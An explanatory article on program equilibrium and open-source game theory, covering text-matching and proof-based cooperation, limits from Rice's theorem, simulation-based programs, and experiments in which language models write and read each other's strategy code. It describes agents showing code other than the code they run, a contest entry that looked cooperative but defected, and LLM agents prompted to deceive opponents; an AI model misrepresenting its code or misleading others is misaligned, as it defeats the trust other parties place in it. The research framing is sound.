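# Whether the code an agent shows is the code that decides its choice

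## Programs that read each other, and what the model assumes

In game theory, a program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the text of the others and then outputs an action. Economists and computer scientists have returned to this setting several times since the 1980s, because programs that can read each other can cooperate in games where players who simply choose an action have no reason to. The result interests people who work on AI because software agents, unlike humans, have source code that they could hand over.

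The standard model also assumes that an agent's *displayed program*, the code it shows or claims to be running, is the same as its *running program*, the code that produces its action. The proofs of cooperation depend on this assumption.

### The game

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with no binding agreement and no reputation to protect. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

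| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In Filan's February 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies multi-agent AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the same game in dollars. Each player either takes one dollar or has three dollars sent to the other player. Subtracting one dollar from every result gives the table above.

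Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1), and it lowers the other player's payoff by 3. So two self-interested players both defect and get 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

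Now let the players submit programs. Write $\mathrm{run}(p \,\|\, q)$ for the action that program $p$ outputs when it receives the text of program $q$. If player 1 submits $p$ and player 2 submits $q$, their actions are $\mathrm{run}(p \,\|\, q)$ and $\mathrm{run}(q \,\|\, p)$, and the payoffs come from the table. Call player 1's resulting payoff $U_1(p, q)$. The pair $(p, q)$ is a *program equilibrium* if

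$$U_1(p, q) \ge U_1(p', q) \quad \text{for every program } p',$$

and the same holds for player 2. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the term in 2004. It is a Nash equilibrium one level up, in the game of choosing programs. Some recent work, such as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), uses the name "open-source game" for the same setting.

Submitting programs would change nothing if the programs could not read each other. As Oesterheld points out, a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates is just a slow way of cooperating. Reading adds new equilibria but doesn't remove the old one, since two programs that ignore their input and always defect are still in equilibrium.

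### Matching texts

Tennenholtz's example of a new equilibrium uses a one-line program, $M$, that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to $M$ and defects otherwise. $M$ compares the two files character by character. The argument that two copies of $M$ are in equilibrium goes as follows.

1. Both players submit $M$. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
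2. Suppose player 1 alone switches to some other program $N$, as clever as you like.
3. The text of $N$ differs from the text of $M$. Player 2's program, which is still $M$, finds the mismatch and defects.
4. Against a defector, $N$ earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so the switch does not pay. The same goes for player 2.

The argument depends on step 3. In the plain game, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 because the other player's move stays the same. Here, a player can change their move only by changing their text, which also changes the other player's move.

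The same device supports much more than fair cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can deliver any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0. Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 0.8 on average and the second gets 2.4. The first player still has no reason to switch programs, because the second would then always defect, and the first would get at most 0. The theorem excludes an outcome where one player always cooperates and the other always defects, because the cooperator would get −1, which is below the minimum.

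McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each proposed text matching before Tennenholtz did. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of recursion theory, so the two programs would defect against each other even though they use the same idea.

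A stray space or an added comment breaks the match, and so does writing the same rule in a different order, such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two programmers who want the payoff of 2 must agree on an exact text before they play, so most of the coordination has to happen outside the game.

### Searching for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Most people first think of simulation, in which a program runs the other one and copies what it does. If both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither ever outputs anything.

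LaVictoire and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs once programs are coded as numbers. The original FairBot uses an oracle to determine whether a proof of any length exists, so no real computer could run it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) define a version that halts because it checks only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if it finds none that works. Duclaux and colleagues spell its name DupocBot, which stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

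Simple opponents give simple results. Against a program that always defects, the claim "it cooperates with me" is false, no proof turns up, and DupocBot defects too. Against a program that always cooperates, a short proof exists, and DupocBot finds it if $k$ leaves enough room. (It then settles for 2 where it could have taken 3. LaVictoire and colleagues count this as a flaw, and they designed a further program, PrudentBot, to correct it.)

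Most people asked what DupocBot does against a copy of itself wrongly expect it to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty, gave them about five minutes to discuss it, and report that around 95% expected defection. Critch (2016) reports in an earlier paper, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question got it wrong at first, himself included. It is natural to reason that each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and that neither has code for cooperating without one, so both searches will fail and both programs will defect.

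In fact, for large enough $k$, both programs cooperate. The reason is a result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem. Take any statement $P$. If a proof system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$ itself. In symbols, with $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable":

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

Löb's theorem looks absurd at first because the conditional seems harmless. Critch illustrates the difficulty with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Anyone would grant that if the hypothesis has a proof, it is true. But if the proof system could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A trustworthy system can therefore prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

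For two DupocBots, though, the conditional comes directly from the code, not from any general confidence in the proof system. Let $P$ be the statement "DupocBot, given its own text, cooperates".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. That is exactly what each copy is searching for, so each copy finds it and cooperates. Then $P$ is true.
2. This reasoning uses nothing except the text of the program, so the proof system can carry it out. The system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".
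3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
4. If $k$ is large enough, that proof falls within the search. Both copies find it and cooperate, and each player gets 2.

The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the endless regress with a single sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence $\Psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$". Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Then the system can prove "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$", and since checking a proof is mechanical, it can also prove that $\Psi$ is provable. Together these give a proof of $P$, which makes the programs cooperate. So if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$. This conclusion is equivalent to $\Psi$, so the argument has proved $\Psi$. Hence $\Psi$ is provable, and the programs cooperate.

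When proof length is limited, all these proofs must be shown to stay within the limit. The main result of Critch's 2016 paper is a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. Duclaux and colleagues have since derived the cooperation result for one fully specified proof system and verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The two programs can cooperate without being copies, which is a real improvement on text matching. LaVictoire and colleagues show that it is enough for each program to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The same argument then applies, going from one program to the other and back. The programs can have different authors and programming languages, and can even search in different proof systems, within limits.

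These results don't depend on the programs having generous rules. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot's rule gives a program that defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same theorem, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. The self-fulfilling statement is now that they defect. The program does even worse against DupocBot, where it gets −1 because, as Duclaux and colleagues proved, it cooperates while DupocBot defects.

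DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything the system proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and if the system is sound, the other program does cooperate. This holds for any opponent and any value of $k$, and the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

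This also shows that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A player could earn more than 2 only by defecting against a cooperator, which pays 3, and DupocBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same division in its account of FairBot, using Löb's theorem to show that cooperation happens and checking separately that no player gains by deviating.

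### Three assumptions

Soundness is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the program whose code DupocBot received. Three more conditions must hold before DupocBot's proof about that program can be used to predict how an opponent will act.

1. The displayed program is the running program.
2. It is still the running program when the agent makes its choice.
3. A reader can work out the program's action from its text.

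In Tennenholtz's model, the rules of the game ensure that the program a player shows is the one that acts, and that this remains true until the choice is made. The players submit their programs, written in an agreed language, to a shared computer, which acts as a referee and runs what it received. The computer executes the same file that the other program reads. The notation reflects this by using $p$ for both roles. In $\mathrm{run}(p \,\|\, q)$, $p$ is the program that runs, and in $\mathrm{run}(q \,\|\, p)$, it is the text that the opponent reads. A player who wants to act differently must submit a different $p$, and the opponent reads that one.

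The model also doesn't let players change their minds. Each player submits a program once and cannot edit it before it runs. Without these two features, step 3 of the text-matching argument would fail, since a player could change its move without changing the text.

Tennenholtz notes that the computer runs the programs but need not be the authority that carries out the strategies they select. In his example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. The shared computer can output "allow", but whether the disk then opens depends on who controls it. If the owner can ignore the output, the owner's decision determines the action, rather than the program the opponent read. The definition computes payoffs directly from the programs' outputs, so the theorem does not account for this possibility.

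Without a referee to ensure that the code an agent shows is the code it runs, a model has to assume it. Critch and colleagues write each agent as a Python function with text attached. The function acts, and the opponent reads the text. They specify that the text is a valid copy of the function, and they state in the abstract that their results concern institutions with full visibility into each other's "true operating procedures". This assumption is fine for a theorem, but Python does not prevent a programmer from attaching different text.

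Most of the applications people have in mind have no referee to run the published code. Oesterheld imagines someone who runs a charity with an AI system and publishes what they say is the source code that decides its donations. The charity runs the code on its own machine, where readers can't see it. Hardware that reports which software it loaded might help link the published code to that machine, as might proofs or outside tests of which model produced an output. Agents that can never exchange a signal can't use any of these methods, so they must rely on what each can infer about the other.

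Even a truthful listing describes the agent only at the time of reading. Critch and colleagues also apply their model to institutions, treating bylaws and policies as source code, and institutions amend their bylaws. If an agent can rewrite itself the next day, it is unclear how far a reader can rely on the code it showed. It might help to put the program on a blockchain, where its author cannot easily change it, or for the two agents to build a third one together and let it act for both. A reader may also misread the code, and it is unclear how much cooperation survives when commitments reach the other side with errors.

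The referee does nothing to secure the remaining assumption, unlike the others, that a reader can work out a program's action. Tennenholtz's paper barely needs this assumption. His language has no loops, so every program halts. $M$ only compares two files and never has to predict what an unfamiliar program will do. Duclaux and colleagues likewise admit only programs that halt against every other admissible program. But a program can halt and still be very hard to predict, and DupocBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify within its budget. With $k = 10$, it could not prove even that an always-cooperating program cooperates, because the proof is longer than ten characters. Critch and colleagues say the opponent must cooperate *legibly*, so code that cooperates but is too tangled to verify earns no reward.

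Actual programs have had trouble making use of each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received their opponents' source code, analysing it was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A successor tournament instead gave programs a protected way to simulate their opponents. Oesterheld told Filan about an early contest, probably from around 2014, in which entrants checked each other's code for particular words. As he recalls, the winner contained such words and defected anyway. He likes the proof-based work but wonders which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Filan interprets the proofs as stand-ins for well-founded beliefs. Oesterheld agrees but notes that this leaves some distance between the mathematics and any real use. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do rather than running DupocBot's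 search, which is impractical to complete.

The consequences also depend on which assumption fails. If the other program's code is illegible and DupocBot cannot work out what it does, DupocBot defects. The players may miss a cooperation worth 2, but DupocBot never gets −1. If the displayed code is false or outdated, DupocBot can find a valid proof that the displayed program cooperates, cooperate in turn, and get −1 because a different program acts. Soundness protects DupocBot from that result only if the code it reads is the code that acts.

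Illegibility remains a problem even when the referee is honest and everyone submits exactly the code they run. A larger budget $k$ is enough for an opponent whose proof is merely long, but no budget would help against a program whose choice cannot be computed from its text.

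## A program whose choice cannot be computed from its text

No single procedure can work out from the text of every program, correctly and in finite time, whether that program will cooperate. This is true even if the referee is honest, so that the displayed program is the running program, and the reader has unlimited time. Players can manage without such a procedure, but each known method has a drawback.

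### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever outputs "defect", even though anyone can check whether the program's text contains that word.

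"Cooperates with me" is not a trivial property, since some programs have it and some don't. The proof for this property builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm, $H$, existed, someone could write a program $G$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ halts when given its own text. $G$ then runs forever if $p$ halts, and halts if $p$ runs forever. Given its own text, $G$ would halt if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

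Let $r$ be the reader's program, and suppose a test $T$ takes any text $q$ and answers "yes" if $\mathrm{run}(q \,\|\, r)$ is cooperation and "no" otherwise. Pick any program $M$ and any input for it.

1. Write a program $q_M$ that ignores its opponent's text, runs $M$ on the chosen input, and cooperates once $M$ halts.
2. If $M$ halts, $q_M$ cooperates with $r$. If $M$ runs forever, $q_M$ never outputs anything, so it does not cooperate.
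3. The answer that $T$ gives about $q_M$ is therefore also the answer to whether $M$ halts.
4. Since $M$ could be any program, $T$ would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Anyone can write $q_M$ by pasting $M$ into a template. Suppose $M$ checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. Determining whether this $q_M$ cooperates would therefore settle his conjecture.

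The proof uses programs that may run forever. Tennenholtz excludes such programs, as do Duclaux and colleagues, so an outside observer can run any admitted program and wait for its move. The exclusion doesn't give a player the same ability. Take any program $r$ that always halts, and suppose its author wants it to match the move of whatever program it faces. Write a program $q$ that ignores its input, runs $r$ on the text of $q$, and then outputs the other action. $q$ halts because $r$ does, and their moves against each other always differ. So even among programs that all halt, no program can match every opponent. The move of $q$ can still be computed from its text, but $r$ cannot output that move when it plays $q$.

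### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single test that is right about all programs, but it doesn't make any particular program unreadable. For example, anyone can see that a program whose whole text is "cooperate" cooperates. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, such as whether a program cooperates within a million steps, which a reader can answer by running it for that many steps. And it allows a test that is right whenever it answers "yes" but may also answer "don't know".

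Another option is to restrict what players may submit. Compilers for statically typed languages similarly reject any program that breaks their type rules, including some that would have run without error. A program game could admit only programs that come with a proof of what they do. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking it is mechanical, and an author who wants others to cooperate has a reason to write code that makes the proof short.

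In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) design programs that simulate their opponents. They want to know whether a simulated program's move depends on its private random numbers, but the theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this in general. They instead check whether the program reads the part of memory that holds those numbers. Such reads are easy to observe, but the check also flags harmless programs that read the numbers and ignore them.

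Restrictions can be hard to get right. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to certify programs as "nice", meaning that they don't exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. The inspecting program takes its opponent's text, replaces every call that simulates the inspector with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited program could still defect. This works for a simple program that copies its opponent's move. But the replacement would miss a call that simulates the inspector under a second name, so the rules must forbid renaming. The inspector also fails on a copy of itself, because the copy contains no simulation to replace and the analysis reaches no conclusion. As a result, two programs designed to recognise nice opponents defect against each other.

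Short code can also be hard to read. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, a program of a few lines that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone, although Critch and colleagues had set its move against an always-cooperating program as an easy exercise and given "cooperates" as the answer. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if I cooperate, the other defects", because a conditional with a false first half is true. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem the system can prove that DIMCID defects.

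### Proof search, with defection as the default

DupocBot defects when it finds no proof within its budget that the other program will cooperate, whether that program would have defected or would have cooperated but this was too hard to prove.

A program's default action determines how it fares when its proof search fails. Critch and colleagues also study the mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. With a budget of ten characters, CupodBot cannot prove even that an always-defecting program defects, so it cooperates and gets −1. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it has more than enough room for the proof and defects. A program that defects by default never gets −1 because its budget was too small.

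Critch and colleagues' programs search for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 characters. They point out that their theorems don't depend on the order. If the first string that two DupocBots try is the proof that they cooperate, both stop within a fraction of a second. A programmer could therefore supply the likely proof in advance. But the details of that proof depend on how both programs are implemented, so a search tuned to one kind of opponent is less useful against an unfamiliar program.

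### When a search fails

A faster search would not remove the next difficulty, which concerns the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate it with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose the search succeeds. The proof system is sound, so AntiBot defects. But after a successful search AntiBot cooperates, which is a contradiction.
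2. So the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. The statement "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is therefore true, and it has no proof of at most $k$ symbols.

AntiBot has the same twist as $G$ in the halting argument, but the result is weaker. The statement does have a longer proof, which goes through all the strings of up to $k$ symbols and confirms that none of them is the proof AntiBot searches for. A reader with a much larger budget can do this and learn what AntiBot does. The example rules out a guarantee that whenever a search with budget $k$ fails, the system can prove the resulting move within the same $k$ symbols, since proving that the search failed may take more than $k$ symbols.

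This matters when one program has to predict a move that another makes because its search failed. CupodTrollBot, also from Duclaux and colleagues, searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates if it doesn't. Against DupocBot no such proof exists, so CupodTrollBot cooperates whatever the budget. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove this, and the proof must show in at most $k$ symbols that a search with budget $k$ fails. If such a proof exists, both players get 2. If not, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot cooperates and gets −1.

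Nobody knows which of these happens. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the proof system contained a short one, every statement would have a short proof and searches like CupodTrollBot's would succeed. A proof that such a search fails therefore shows that the system has no contradiction up to about the length searched. For any fixed length $n$, the system can prove that it has no contradiction of up to $n$ symbols, since there are only finitely many strings to check. As Duclaux and colleagues recount, Friedman (in unpublished work of 1979) and Pudlák (in 1986) showed that this proof needs at least $n^{c}$ symbols for some $c > 0$. It is still not known whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

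Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on this question. It also affects PrudentBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues designed to avoid wasting cooperation on unconditional cooperators. Before PrudentBot cooperates, it must prove that its opponent would defect against an always-defecting program. If the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search would fail. The original version has no limit on proof length and does this in a stronger proof system that can rely on the consistency of the first. When proof length is limited, a stronger system no longer solves the problem, and only a higher limit would help. Two copies of PrudentBot with the same high limit both get 2 if the short proofs exist and both get 0 if they don't.

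The open question seems to matter less for whole populations. Duclaux and colleagues simulated mixtures of eight programs in which the programs with higher payoffs spread. All 1,000 starting mixtures ended in full cooperation under the assumption that the short proofs don't exist, and 959 did under the assumption that they do.

### Running the other program

Simulation needs no proofs, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program called the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise it runs the other program on FairBot's text and copies the result.

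When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance $\epsilon$ of being the last, so the chain averages $1/\epsilon$ runs, or 20 if $\epsilon = 0.05$. The innermost copy cooperates, the one that ran it repeats that move, and so on outwards, so both players cooperate with certainty.

It takes one line of algebra to check that switching programs doesn't pay in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Suppose player 1 submits some other program, which cooperates with FairBot with probability $c$. FairBot then cooperates with probability $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)c$. In this game the other player's cooperation is worth 3, and one's own costs 1, so player 1 expects

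$$3\,[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)c] - c \;=\; 3\epsilon + (2 - 3\epsilon)\,c.$$

As long as $\epsilon$ is below 2/3, player 1's payoff rises with $c$, so player 1 does best by cooperating with certainty, which yields 2. Player 1 would prefer a program that cooperates when simulated and defects in the actual game, but the program receives the same text both times, so it cannot tell them apart.

FairBot has to run its opponent against FairBot itself for this to work. A program that instead runs its opponent against a simple test program avoids the regress without any randomness, but it is easy to fool. TitForTatBot, from the collection of Duclaux and colleagues, runs its opponent against an always-cooperating program and copies the result. OBot, from the same collection, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with everyone, even a constant defector. OBot cooperates with the always-cooperating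 program, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot, which gets −1.

As Cooper and colleagues point out, simulation also treats two programs the same if they act the same, however their code is worded, and it works on programs that are hard to interpret. An $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

Against a program that always defects, the $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot loses $\epsilon$ on average and the defector gains $3\epsilon$. Making $\epsilon$ smaller reduces the loss but lengthens the simulations. A real computer also needs a time limit, which brings back the problem of the failed search. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot would cooperate with an $\epsilon$-grounded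 FairBot if the simulation showed in time that FairBot cooperates, but it can time out first.

With three players, each program runs two others, so each run starts $2(1-\epsilon)$ further runs on average. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 1.8, and the tenth generation alone contains about 357 runs on average. A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but that simulation may not reveal which player to punish. If player 2 defects in it, player 2 may only have been responding to a defection by player 3.

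Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below $\epsilon$. If this count, $T$, is zero, the program moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the list, with between 1 and $T$ numbers removed from the start, and chooses its move based on theirs. Shortening the list lowers the count for the simulated programs, so the nesting is never more than $T$ levels deep and the programs halt with probability 1. The simulated moves resemble the history of a repeated game and show which program defected first.

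Halting with probability 1 does not guarantee a finite expected running time. With two players, the number of runs at least doubles with each extra level, while the chance of reaching another level falls only by a factor of $1-\epsilon$, so the expected number of runs is infinite when $\epsilon$ is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues prove this in the longer 2024 version of *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They also show that, because most of the runs are duplicates, a program that stores and reuses each result has a finite expected running time, which is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ if its own decision rule is fast.

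The shared random numbers also matter. In an example from the same version, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, up to two defectors, chosen in numerical order, get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates acting together can therefore hold the third to 9, and with shared random numbers the equal split of 10 is an equilibrium.

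Without shared random numbers, pirate 1 can average more than 10 by submitting a program that defects with probability 3/4 and makes the same choice at every level of a simulation. Each of the other two pirates independently sees the defection in its own simulations with probability 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, since the first pirate in line always gets paid. Cooper and colleagues also show that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text matching can.

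### Weights as source code

A neural network's ordinary program code is short and mostly multiplies and adds. The system's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Joey Marcellino objected that the "source code" in arguments about cooperating superintelligences will probably be a neural network, and that it is then far from clear that anyone could compute the proofs. One reply doubted that superintelligent systems would still be built this way. Cooper and colleagues agree that proving things about the output of a large network may be "difficult or impossible", which is one of their reasons for preferring simulation.

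The hard part of reading a network is establishing what it does on all the inputs that nobody has run. This difficulty does not come from Rice's theorem, because a network of fixed size does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so it always halts if the length of its answer is capped. Anyone who has the weights and the exact input can run it.

Researchers do prove statements of that kind about some networks, typically that no image within a small distance of a given image gets a different label. A yearly competition compares the tools they use. Each task pairs a network with a formal specification, usually a range for the input numbers and a condition on the output numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on eight teams and a set of 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.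 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), summarises the following year's contest, which again compared the tools on scalability and speed.

"Cooperates with me" is hard to put in that form for a language model. The inputs would be all the texts in which the other player's program might appear, and the output might be a long argument that ends in a decision. Duclaux and colleagues, writing in late 2026, list the gap between their small programs and large networks among the problems that remain. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, to help. For now, someone with full access to a network's weights may still be unable to tell what it will do under a particular condition.

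A language model's choice depends on its weights and on everything in its input, including the operator's instructions, stored notes and the results of earlier searches. A reader who has only the weights sees none of this input. Cooper and colleagues mention games in which the submitted programs are prompts that a model interprets. A reader of such a prompt also needs to know which model will interpret it.

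Most language models also pick their words partly at random, so a reader who runs the same model on the same input may get a different decision from the one the agent actually makes. Proof-based cooperation can still work in principle. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. For large proof-search budgets and $q = 0.9$, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent. Without a proof, a reader has to estimate the probability from repeated runs, and a model that defects 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never defecting in 100 runs.

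## Language models that submit programs and read their opponents' programs

A language model's weights are hard to read, but the model can write a short program and let that program play for it. The opponent can then read a page of Python instead of billions of numbers.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why neural networks can't simply take each other's weights as input. First, a network big enough to take in its opponent's weights has more weights than the opponent, so the opponent would have to grow to read it, and so on. Second, reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, so two networks that act identically can look entirely different. Source code avoids both problems, and language models are trained on a great deal of it.

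### Predicting what a program will do

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can recognise a cooperative program from its text. They showed twelve models 239 strategies from Axelrod, a Python library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds if its opponent did. They checked the answers by running the programs.

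Names and comments can reveal a strategy, so the models also received one version without comments or class names and another in which a tool had scrambled every name. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models. "Reasoning" means that the model was prompted to think step by step before answering, which o4-mini does without such a prompt.

| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
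|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answer only | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Random guessing would get half of these right. The better models score almost as well without the names, so they seem to follow the logic of the code. But even at its best, o4-mini misjudged about 29 of the 239 programs. The 85 programs that use random numbers were significantly harder. For some of them, the "correct" answer depends partly on luck, since a program that cooperates with probability 95% in each round has only about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting.

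Reading a real opponent's program would be harder than this test. Nobody wrote the Axelrod strategies to mislead a language model, and the library is public, so the models' training data may have included writing about these strategies, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. The question also concerns a single opponent that always cooperates, so a reader could answer it by running the program for ten rounds. DupocBot, by contrast, has to determine what a program does against DupocBot itself, which creates the regress. Newer models probably read code better than these, but the differences would remain even if they scored higher on this test.

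### Paired play

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other for ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, both copies wrote a plan in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played a game. Before writing, each copy saw the code its opponent had submitted in the previous meta-round. When the programs ran, each received the opponent's current code as a string of text.

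The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for ten rounds, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid that holds one red coin and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for picking up either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The agents differed only in their instructions. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and some could mislead the opponent wherever it helped them. All three kinds generally scored highest when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two kinds took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

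The programs also largely stopped reading each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how far the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions and found that the influence was greatest in the first meta-round, then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat uses the history of moves and doesn't need the opponent's source code, so the cooperation in this game is mostly the familiar kind that repetition makes possible.

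The models kept responding to the programs they had read. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of strategies after the first meta-round as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. The models did most of their reading between games, when they wrote their next programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner computed how a mixed population would evolve if the kinds of agent with above-average payoffs spread. In the Coin Game, score maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. They call such end states approximate program equilibria. The approximation is rough, because the calculation compares three sets of instructions rather than every possible program, and each set can lead the model to write many different programs.

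A smaller experiment came closer to Tennenholtz's text matching. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that would cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar enough to its own, without agreeing on a text first. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that models can loosen the exact match that makes CliqueBot brittle, but the prompt had suggested counting words such as "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, cooperating at first, and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Tit-for-tat would also sustain mutual cooperation without comparing any code, and an opponent can change the word count by inserting words that don't affect its choices.

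### What the deceptive agents did

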